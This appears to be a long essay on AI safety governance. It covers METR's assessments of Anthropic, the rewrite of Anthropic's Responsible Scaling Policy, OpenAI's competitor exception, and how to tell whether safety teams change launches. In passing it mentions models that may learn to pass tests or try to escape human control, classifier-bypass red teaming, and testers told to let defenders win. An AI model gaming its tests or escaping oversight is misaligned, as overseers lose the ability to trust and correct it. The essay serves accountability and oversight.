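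However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public never saw it. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable safety reason as well as a commercial one. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the missing evidence, Anthropic declined to supply it. Pip White of Anthropic replied that the company accepted "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

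Greater access therefore let METR reach better-informed conclusions, but it also left the public more dependent on METR's judgement. The October review, which was based on a single document, was published in full.

### Whether dependent assessors go easy

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

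Refusing payment doesn't remove this problem. An evaluator without access to the strongest models can't do its work, hire good researchers or stay relevant, so losing access could hurt METR more than losing a fee. METR depends on AI companies for next year's access, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on factories for next year's contract. This could affect METR's findings even if nobody there lied. Someone might choose the gentler of two defensible phrases, or decide not to pursue an awkward question in the last week of an evaluation.

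METR's published criticism is evidence that it doesn't simply try to please Anthropic. It found the February evidence inadequate, doubted the monitoring in October and disclosed the redactions in November, and Anthropic continued to work with it after each of the first two reviews. But METR agreed with the company in all three cases that the risk was low, and outsiders can't see what an assessor chose to leave out. The real test will come when an assessor concludes that a model is too dangerous to use after the company has already spent billions of dollars on it.

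Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, raises a different difficulty. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a company's training may simply have taught the model to do well on the available tests. Even an honest, well-paid and fully independent assessor would still have to rely heavily on judgement. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence, so that more people can argue about it.

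This is a good reason to treat an assessor's conclusion as one informed opinion, but a weaker reason to do without assessors, since companies are unlikely to publish everything and the people inside METR have found real mistakes.

### Terms to ask for in the contract

Safety staff rarely negotiate the assessor's contract, but they can often comment on a draft. The Gujarat experiment suggests starting with who hires the assessor. A committee of independent directors is a better choice than the executive in charge of launches, and giving the assessor a fixed two-year term would stop the company from replacing a critical one after the first report. It would be better still for several companies to pay into a common fund and for someone else to assign the assessors, but one company can't arrange that alone.

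The assessor should also have a right to evidence from before the launch decision, and a set date for receiving it. The company can keep control of its most sensitive systems if the assessor publishes a list of the requests the company refused, as Transluce plans to do. Such a list would do little harm to a company that refuses one request for a good reason.

Redaction needs the most careful wording. "Confidential information" could cover nearly everything in an AI company, including evidence of a broken promise. An invented clause might read:

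> The company may remove details that would help someone steal a model, cause serious harm or copy a training method. It may not remove a finding for being unfavourable. It will finish its review within 15 working days. The assessor may publicly describe what the company removed and say whether readers could reach the same conclusion without it. The full report will go to the board's safety committee and the head of safety testing on the day the company's executives receive it.

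The last sentence matters most to people inside the company. Without it, an executive could receive a critical report, negotiate over the wording for months and show colleagues only the final version. The head of testing would learn about a serious criticism at the same time as journalists. The sentence lets testers start fixing the problem immediately, even if the public never sees the details.

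The contract should also let employees talk to the assessor without their manager present. It should name someone who can tell them within a day what they can share, because an employee who has to wait two weeks will probably keep quiet.

The company should have to answer each finding in writing within, say, 30 days, and either name the person who will fix the problem or explain why it won't be fixed. For the most serious findings, the launch should wait until the chief executive signs the answer.

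A second assessor should occasionally repeat a small part of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also considers repeatable tests important. Repeating even one test in ten would give the first assessor a reason to be careful and show the company's staff how much the results depend on who runs the tests.

Finally, the contract should make it awkward to end the arrangement early. It shouldn't ban dismissal completely, because the company may need to remove an assessor who leaks secrets or does poor work. But it should leave both sides free to publish their reasons and let the assessor finish any report already under way. An assessor with these protections can more safely choose harsher wording.

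## Revising a promise that has become too costly

An outside assessor may catch a company breaking its promise, but the company can often avoid that by rewriting the promise first, sometimes for good reason. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, language models were essentially chatbots, and the company had to guess what safeguards much stronger models would need. By early 2026 some of those safeguards looked extremely expensive. In February the company dropped its implied promise to pause whenever it couldn't make a model safe enough.

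### Why an expensive threshold distorts testing

Suppose a company isn't sure whether its new model has crossed a capability threshold. It expects to lose 20 units if the model is dangerous and it has done nothing. If crossing the threshold only means adding safeguards, and the company would lose 2 units by adding them, it should add them whenever it puts the chance of danger above 10%, because 10% of 20 is 2. If crossing means a pause, and the company would lose 15 units by pausing, the chance has to be above 75%. If it would lose 25, no test result would be enough to justify pausing.

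A company that puts the chance at 40% would therefore add the safeguards but refuse the pause, even though the model and the tests are the same. This can happen without anyone lying, for example when an executive asks for one more test or a tester settles on the more convenient reading of an unclear result.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes his experience of this problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. People understood the old policy to require protection against hackers working for governments once models reached the next thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without stopping or nearly stopping development, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't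 think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he is not a neutral source.

The difficulty was already visible on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's job. The company admitted that crossing was becoming hard to rule out, and that ruling it out depended on more subjective judgements than it liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. It had already promised to publish a report on that risk for every clearly stronger model, whatever it decided about the threshold. This was sensible, because safety staff no longer had to win the argument about the threshold before the work could start. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold.

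### What Anthropic removed and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 version omits this sentence.

The old promise always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They wrote the assessment for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, though the views are their own. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader escape clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.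 Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic can't make acceptable | Implied promise to pause | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting models from government-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards already in use | Required | Still required |
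| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic could lower its own | Anthropic starts lower, and does more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead |

The last row matters a lot inside the company. Under the old policy, an executive who wanted weaker safeguards had to show that competitors were careless. Now a safety advocate who wants stronger safeguards may have to show that competitors are careful, which is harder to do from outside those companies.

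Anthropic replaced the old system with three things. The first was a set of recommendations on what every leading developer should do as models become more capable. At the highest thresholds, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that even a government-backed team couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to argue for these recommendations but doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't.

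Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The goals aren't binding, but the company reports on whether it has met them. One goal from February 2026 was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October. Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in succeeding, so the goal probably wasn't trivial, but the company both set the target and judged the result.

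The third replacement was the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. The report must estimate how dangerous the company's models are, including the riskiest ones used only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. If the company's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, which gives the trust a veto in that one situation.

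### Four more versions by July

The trust gained further powers in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and it receives regular briefings. METR reviewed parts of the August report, although the trust had not requested an outside review, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The trust still has no vote on changes to the policy itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

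That July version also reduced what many employees can read. Previously, all staff with ordinary security clearance were to receive the complete Risk Reports. Now Anthropic has to give the complete reports to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a lightly redacted version. The company explained that it was growing and that some of the information was very sensitive. But a tester who gets only the redacted version may no longer be able to check whether the report describes their work accurately.

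The most important changes were to the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February Anthropic defined it as fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling the rate at which AI systems improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company chose the first meaning, which sets a higher threshold because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of improvement.

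In July Anthropic also ruled out cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year, a chip shortage would have cut it to 5, and AI tools bring it back to 10. The tools have doubled the pace from what it would have been, but this doesn't count under the July wording because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which isn't happening in this example.

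Both changes are defensible, and the company published its reasons, but both made the threshold harder to reach while its models were getting closer to it. The July wording took effect a week before the date on which the August Risk Report assessed the models, and METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These facts don't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. An employee who suspected this would have had trouble proving it, and one who wanted to defend the company would have had nearly as much trouble disproving it.

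### The case for targets a company can reach

Karnofsky argues that a public goal works best when it is ambitious, achievable and "robustly beneficial", meaning it will still look like a good use of effort if circumstances change. He gives the analogy of a 5K, which he would run faster if he aimed for his personal record rather than the world record.

His main evidence is the contrast between Anthropic's ASL-3 work and its preparations for the next level. The jailbreak protections for ASL-3 were hard but possible. The next level was so daunting that staff could only gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline came late. By his account, the old policy's strictest requirements had the least effect on daily work.

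A goal can also be achievable but wrong, and Karnofsky suspects this is true of the focus on model weights. Once a company has published a specific target, people may keep working on it after they have stopped believing in it, or do the minimum that satisfies its wording. He also fears that a rule most employees consider unreasonable will turn them against safety work in general.

He doesn't think a pause by one company would help much either. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and more than nine months later it still couldn't show that there was a high risk of its model helping someone build a weapon. It had supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. A company that paused on such evidence might not persuade anyone else to stop, and competitors could use the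 time to catch up.

This argument is convincing about the old security targets but less convincing as a reason for having no binding conditions. Anthropic could, for example, have kept a promise to delay a release until its testers had finished, which is achievable. Williams and Freund suggest two other binding conditions: a minimum for staffing or spending on the Roadmap's goals, and a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain level.

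### People who relied on the promise

The reader who disputed the success of Anthropic's classifiers also objected to the rewrite. Anthropic employees had told this reader more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. They had also said outsiders should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. The reader had long considered the security targets impossible and had predicted that the company would change them, but employees dismissed the warning. Karnofsky and this reader therefore agree that the targets were unrealistic, but disagree about how much a company owes to people who believed it.

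Other critics argued that people had chosen where to work partly because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a firm commitment and is responsible for that, but he objects to treating every loosening as dishonourable. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", and that people should judge each revision on its merits.

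Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose remarks critics quoted, answered that the old text had been clear about when the company would pause, and that whether the company might change the text was a separate question. He is correct, but the distinction doesn't help someone who has to use the promise in an argument. Schelling's house buyer gains from a $5,000 bet only if the person he bet with will insist on collecting. If the buyer can cancel the bet as soon as the seller asks for $17,000, the seller has no reason to take it seriously.

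The worst case for safety advocates is a promise that applies only when it is easy to keep, because executives would probably agree in those cases anyway. When an advocate quotes the Roadmap at a difficult meeting, someone may also reply that the company has dropped bigger promises. However, a promise that executives have privately decided not to keep gives advocates very little leverage, and it may encourage colleagues to avoid finding the evidence that would trigger it.

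Karnofsky replies that the old policy worked as a public goal that leadership supported, and never made people sacrifice everything else to safety. Missing a Roadmap goal can still embarrass the company, annoy executives and hurt someone's performance review. He also says the old policy was hard to change, since he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and needed a year to achieve it. But he calls it an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

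Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exit, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because it is honest, and they value the new reports, particularly those on models that the public can't use. They were less worried than other critics about losing the promise to pause because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it.

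Williams and Freund still have serious concerns. Releasing a dangerous model in breach of the old promise would have caused a scandal, whereas a Risk Report that admits to high risk and justifies the release probably won't. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without the reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly assesses its own progress, which they compare to grading its own homework.

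### When Anthropic reached the threshold

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold for accelerating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced this on 10 November 2026 in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before the announcement, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it didn't think had met the threshold on its own.

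This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company can be more honest when honesty has milder consequences for it. The threshold developed from one that, by his account, would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down under the old policy. The new policy requires the company to carry out security projects, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and submit its reports on all this to outside review.

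Anthropic may have had other reasons for the announcement, whatever its safety policy required. METR had published its doubts about the August report five days before the filing, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Anthropic also didn't advertise the decision, and two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company was still developing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he wants it to slow down.

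Anthropic held back releases after it had stopped promising to, so the critics were wrong if they assumed it would never pause without the promise. But executives made the decision and can end the pause, and a tester who had wanted it in October could not have pointed to a general rule requiring it.

Employees at Anthropic could cite one passage. It requires the company to delay development and release if it has built, or will soon build, a model that crosses this threshold, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. The delay lasts until the company can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Since 10 November, a safety advocate can reasonably ask whether Anthropic is in that position. An executive who wants to continue can answer that a competitor is probably close behind. Because the passage requires clear evidence of a lead, any uncertainty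 about competitors favours going ahead.

### OpenAI's exception for a reckless competitor

OpenAI dealt with the same worry by keeping its requirements and adding an exception. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company may reduce the safeguards it requires in one area, such as biology, if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

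This gives safety staff more leverage than a general right to revise. A researcher can ask who confirmed the competitor's abilities, and how, and can refuse to help write a public statement that the evidence doesn't support. The rest of the framework also stays in force, so an exception for biology doesn't weaken the rules on cybersecurity.

The weak point is the comparison with the other developer. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless competitor's rate 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective. If a third company has the same exception and then compares itself with OpenAI, it could justify dropping to 4. One careless developer could lower the standard for several careful ones. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has met it.

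Commercial pressure is also greatest when a competitor launches. Executives would probably be considering the exception in the same week they were deciding how quickly to respond with their own launch.

### Rules for changing the promise

In the invented launch decision described earlier, rewording the pledge was the manager's easiest way to ship the product. Good rules for revision make rewording harder but not impossible. They should apply mainly when a company loosens its promise, since there is little reason to delay a stricter one.

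A company should give notice of the new text, perhaps 30 days before it takes effect. Employees can then object while it is still a draft, and outside assessors can say what they could no longer check.

The company should also publish its reasons, including which requirement had become too burdensome and what evidence has changed since it made the promise. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal in its Roadmap simply because it can't meet it. That is a good principle, and it would be useful for the whole policy. After the late tests in the policy's first year, for example, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Its explanation that frequent deadlines were producing rushed tests is believable, but it would have been more believable if Anthropic had given it before missing the deadline.

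A named person has to approve the change, and it shouldn't be the person responsible for the launch date. The company should also publish a marked-up comparison of the old and new text. After a complete rewrite, nearly every line would be marked, so a list of each old promise and what happened to it would be more useful. Williams and Freund had to work out much of this for themselves in February.

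Finally, a change shouldn't apply to a launch that is already under review, or to a model that testers are already comparing with a threshold. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first had to meet that standard. If the old wording is unworkable, a company can grant an exception for the current launch and record it in the log.

| Rule | Anthropic's version 3.4 | OpenAI's 2025 framework |
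|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | No. Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect | No notice period |
| Stated reasons | Mostly. It only has to record the differences, but it usually explains them | Partly. It must publicly acknowledge an adjustment made because of a competitor |
| Named approver | Yes. The board, after consulting the trust | Yes. OpenAI's leadership, after a recommendation from its safety group |
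| Old and new text compared | Partly. It has published marked-up versions of several smaller revisions, but not of the February rewrite | Partly. It listed the main changes from the previous version |
| No change during a pending launch | No | No |

California's SB 53 fills one of these gaps by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Publication comes after the change, so it doesn't give advance notice. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the law, so the requirement may not apply to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

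Advocates who can get only one new rule should probably ask for the last one in the table. Executives can accept it fairly easily because they remain free to change anything before the next launch. It would also stop the manager from rewording the promise for the current launch, which is the easiest option. The manager would then have to keep the promise, ask for an exception or break it.

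## Telling influence from box-ticking

Rules about revision can stop a company from quietly weakening its promise, but they don't show whether the promise affects any decision. A safety team may have a published framework, a named owner and a yearly audit without ever changing a launch. The team and the directors who read its reports need evidence of what the company would have done without these measures.

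### Two ways to fail

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell described two kinds of decoupling: a gap between policy and practice, when people don't follow a policy, and a gap between means and ends, when they follow it to little effect. They argued that researchers had concentrated on the first, while the second was more common and did more damage.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they kept their managers under control, and many announced programmes to buy back their own shares. Some bought the shares and others largely did not. *Explaining institutional decoupling*, by Westphal and Zajac, examines why. An investigator can tell which companies carried out their programmes by counting the shares they bought. Similarly, an investigator can check whether an AI company gave testers their promised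 15 days by comparing the date they received the model with its release date.

Those dates won't show whether the tests were any good. Bromley and Powell described how an organization that can't tell whether its work achieves its aim tends to grow more complicated internally, keep reforming itself, and divert resources from its main goals. In an AI company, the signs might be a new committee every year, a framework that is always under revision, and testers who spend more time writing reports than testing. These signs are reasons to look closer, but they aren't proof, since a company may also revise its framework because it has learned something.

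The right remedy depends on which problem a company has. If product teams are skipping tests, a stronger owner or an outside assessor may help. If the tests are poor, stricter enforcement will just make people run more poor tests.

Neither problem has to involve dishonesty. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. They found that companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. When local offices responded without coordination from the centre, the departure could be deliberate or unplanned. A product team at an AI company might skip a review because nobody told it that the policy covered updates to old models. An advocate who accuses that team of bad faith may lose a useful ally.

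### Outside pressure and committed executives

In *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance* (1999), Gary Weaver, Linda Treviño and Philip Cochran used survey answers and public records from large American companies to study why some corporate ethics programmes reach daily work and others don't. They distinguished between practices built into ordinary business and practices that are easy to keep separate from it. Employees can sign a code of conduct and file it away, but managers find it harder to ignore ethics when it affects their performance reviews.

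Outside pressure was associated with ethics practices that are easy to keep separate from a company's everyday work. Companies whose top managers were committed to ethics tended to have both these practices and ones that are harder to separate. The survey can't prove that the managers' commitment came first, and an ethics officer with a strong programme may think better of the executives who approved it.

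The result fits the AI companies' behaviour before the Paris summit, when a deadline got several of them to publish frameworks but nobody had the job of checking what they did next. Outside pressure can still be useful, but a document will satisfy a general expectation of good behaviour much more easily than it will satisfy an inspector who asks to see last month's launch decisions. When the pressure is only general, a safety advocate should look for signs that executives have changed something they care about, such as what earns a product manager a bonus.

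### What a scorecard can show

Outsiders usually have to judge companies by their documents. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for the 2023 pledge, which 16 companies had signed by July 2024. They divided its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each indicator, a company earned a point if its own publications through the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

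The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the pledge's vague wording.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The average is six points higher in the detailed results, at 23%, because Palantir gets full marks there on the grounds that it doesn't seem to develop frontier models. A low score may also reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. At the other extreme, the average for watermarking and similar ways of labelling AI-made images and sound was 92%, partly because companies automatically got full marks if their main models didn't produce either.

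For safety advocates, the most relevant indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To earn this point, a company had to name such a team, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Google's trust and safety team carried out ethics reviews and impact assessments before launches. Inflection's policy authorized its safety team to block malicious users and add safeguards.

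These arrangements are good to have, but a team can review every product and still be overruled every time. A policy can also stay published after the people it describes have left. Inflection's policy dated from 2023, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the company's co-founders and most of its staff. Outsiders reading the policy at the end of 2024 couldn't tell how much of the safety team was left.

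A missing point is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI failed this indicator because Wang and colleagues found its Safety and Security Committee but no mention of a trust and safety team. Anthropic failed too, although its policy by then required a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve certain releases. The officer isn't a trust and safety team, so the researchers applied their rule correctly. But someone using this indicator to find out which company's safety staff could delay a launch might easily pick the wrong company.

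The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. This may be a fair way to score whether a company did something it promised, but it doesn't measure whether children are safer.

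A scorecard is more useful for starting a conversation inside the company. An employee can show a manager a score of zero and ask whether the company hasn't done the work or just hasn't shown evidence of it. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did to meet each part of it and whether they would have done it anyway. To answer the last question, a safety team will need to keep better records than most teams do.

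### Better wording, same limits

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the companies' own policies instead of the White House pledge. Working for the nonprofit SaferAI, they scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before the February 2026 rewrite.

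A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion from its rivals would have scored 54%. Its lead over the median would have been largest on governance, where it would have scored 75% against 20%. Governance includes who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them. This is encouraging for anyone drafting a new version, because other companies have already published most of the wording.

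But Stelling and colleagues took the documents at face value. They checked whether a framework described a process, but couldn't judge whether it was any good. They gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee on risk, although the company's leadership can reject the committee's advice. A framework could also score well for defining a capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

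Companies may even find it easiest to write strong commitments when they don't expect to act on them. Companies outside the five that SaferAI treats as leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers say one possible explanation is that these companies face less pressure to do what they publish. SaferAI also helped write the framework of one of them, G42, which came third with 24%. xAI, one of the five leading developers, released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

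### Testers who were supposed to lose

Interviews can show how people in a company treat safety work when outsiders won't see it. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Red teamers attack an AI system to find its faults before users do.

One participant, an engineer at an e-commerce company, said with unusual frankness that the company wouldn't be the least compliant, "but we'll aim to be the second least". The engineer reasoned that safety violations were common in the industry, so regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that the safest company would give its customers a worse experience. A company like this may well have a red team, a policy and a record of tests, and would earn points for all three.

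Other participants described tests that a system could pass while still being dangerous. One received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see if a government chatbot would repeat any of them. A harmful answer that used none of those words would have passed. This resembles the paperwork Waldman found in privacy, except that these participants were running real tests.

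Eleven participants said red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win, because this would save trouble later. In another exercise, the testers broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and furious managers ordered the testers to stop.

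Staffing was another clue. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

A tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up had a more promising experience. The app's early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required, which put everyone under pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. The joke is a good sign, because a product director has little reason to quarrel with testers whose results can't affect the release.

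Ren and colleagues found their participants through social networks and personal referrals. More than half had less than a year of experience, and five were university researchers. Their accounts show how a company can run tests without wanting to learn much from them, but not how common this is in China, let alone at the largest American developers.

### What to look for inside the company

Employees, directors and outside assessors with good access can look at decisions as well as documents. Five kinds of evidence are worth collecting, though each can mislead:

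| Evidence | Sign of influence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Launches delayed or changed | The product team altered its plan after safety staff objected | If the two teams cooperate early, there may be few delays to count |
| Exceptions refused | The owner turned down senior people, and the refusals held | People may have obtained exceptions informally |
| Budget | Safety staff received the people and computing power they were promised | Most of it may go into writing reports |
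| Sign-off rights | A launch waited because a signature was missing | Nobody may have tested a right that looks strong on paper |
| Treatment of dissenters | People who objected kept their projects and their chances of promotion | The numbers are small, and people leave jobs for many reasons |

Launches are the most direct evidence, but only if someone recorded the original plan. Before each safety review, the product team should write down the planned launch date, the intended customers and the safeguards it expects to use, so that anyone can compare the plan with what the company released. Without this record, people will remember the final version as the original plan, and the safety team may get either too much credit or none.

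The share of requests that product teams accept can rise even when the safety team's influence has not. Suppose a safety team asks for ten changes one year and gets three, a success rate of 30%. The next year it asks only for the three it expects to get, and gets them all. Its success rate rises to 100%, but product teams have made no more changes than before. Some of the ethics workers in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had stopped making requests they expected to be refused. The team should therefore also keep a private list of requests it considered and dropped, with the reason for each.

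Separating requests for exceptions by who made them helps show how much authority the owner has. An owner who refuses junior engineers but approves everything from vice-presidents has little. Checking a month later whether each refusal held also helps, because a determined executive may have gone to someone else for approval.

The team should compare its budget with what the company promised and record when the resources arrived. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, reportedly received far less computing power than the company had promised. The team should also track how testers spend their hours. If they spent 60% of their time testing before the company published its framework and spend 35% now, the promise may be taking time away from the work it was supposed to protect.

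A right to approve launches is harder to assess if nobody has ever used it to block one. Product teams may respect the right so much that they fix every problem early, or they may know that the person who holds it will always sign. It helps to find out what happened the last time the signature was late. If the product team launched anyway and collected the signature afterwards, the right is only a formality.

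How dissenters are treated is the most sensitive thing to check. A director could compare the promotions and departures of everyone who formally objected to a launch in the past two years with those of colleagues in similar jobs. If only five or six people objected, the comparison proves nothing by itself and could easily reveal who they are. Someone outside their management line would probably learn more by asking them privately whether they would object again.

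Even good evidence of influence doesn't show that the promise caused it, because the same executives might have listened anyway. A company can estimate the promise's effect by comparing launches it covers with launches it doesn't. Suppose testing time rose from 6 days to 14 for covered models after the promise, and from 4 days to 5 for other models. The promise might then account for about 7 of the 8 extra days, since testing of the other models also rose by 1 day. The estimate would be wrong if something else, such as a scandal, made executives more careful about the covered models only. Most companies also release too few major models for the estimate to be reliable.

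More testing is useful only if it helps catch problems. To check whether the tests work, the company could build a fault into a trial model and see if the testers find it without being told. It could also look back at serious problems that appeared after release and ask which ones the tests should have caught.

### Google and the late model card

A dispute in 2025 shows how little of this evidence outsiders normally have. On 25 March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card, first to paying subscribers and within days to free users.

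Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, including their safety tests. In Seoul it had promised to be open about how it carried out its framework, except where information was sensitive. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and added more detail later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google denied the accusation.

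Readers had no report during the first weeks of the model's public use. Google was late with its promised report if an "experimental" model that the public can use counts as a release. If it doesn't, Google may have kept to the letter of the pledge, and the fault lies with wording that let a company postpone its report by calling a model experimental.

The harder question is whether Google's safety staff had any influence on the launch. Only months before, Google had been one of the two companies to earn Wang and colleagues' point for empowering such staff. The checklist shows how far the public record goes:

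| Evidence | What outsiders know | What they cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Launches delayed or changed | The model came out about three weeks before its card | Whether safety staff had asked for a delay, or had already obtained changes |
| Exceptions refused | Google considered the card unnecessary for an experimental release | Who decided this, and whether anyone had refused an earlier request |
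| Budget | Google said it had tested the model | How much time, staff and computing power the testers had |
| Sign-off rights | Google had described safety reviews before launches | Whether reviewers approved this launch, and whether they could have stopped it |
| Treatment of dissenters | The best-known critics were outsiders | Whether any employee objected, and what happened to them |

The record fits two very different accounts, and the model card would look much the same in both. The testers may have finished their work, obtained the safeguards they wanted and agreed to release the model while a colleague wrote up the results. Or they may have asked for more time, been refused, and then had to write a document explaining a decision they had opposed.

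Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind only 25% for public disclosure of risks, because its framework listed the abilities it tracked but didn't commit the company to publishing model cards or similar reports. An employee who wanted the model card ready on release day would therefore have had to rely on the looser promises to governments. A sentence requiring the card before anyone outside the company could use the model would have left much less to dispute.

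### Empty promises that became real

A promise can be worth pursuing even if it is mostly for show. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had officially adopted a formula for dividing up its budget, but its officials continued to rely on their own discretion. It still hired people who understood the formula because it needed them to keep up appearances.

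The old officials had adopted the formula for show, but the new staff they recruited had different training and believed it was a better way to make decisions. As these staff grew in number and influence, they pushed the agency to use it in earnest, which the officials had not intended.

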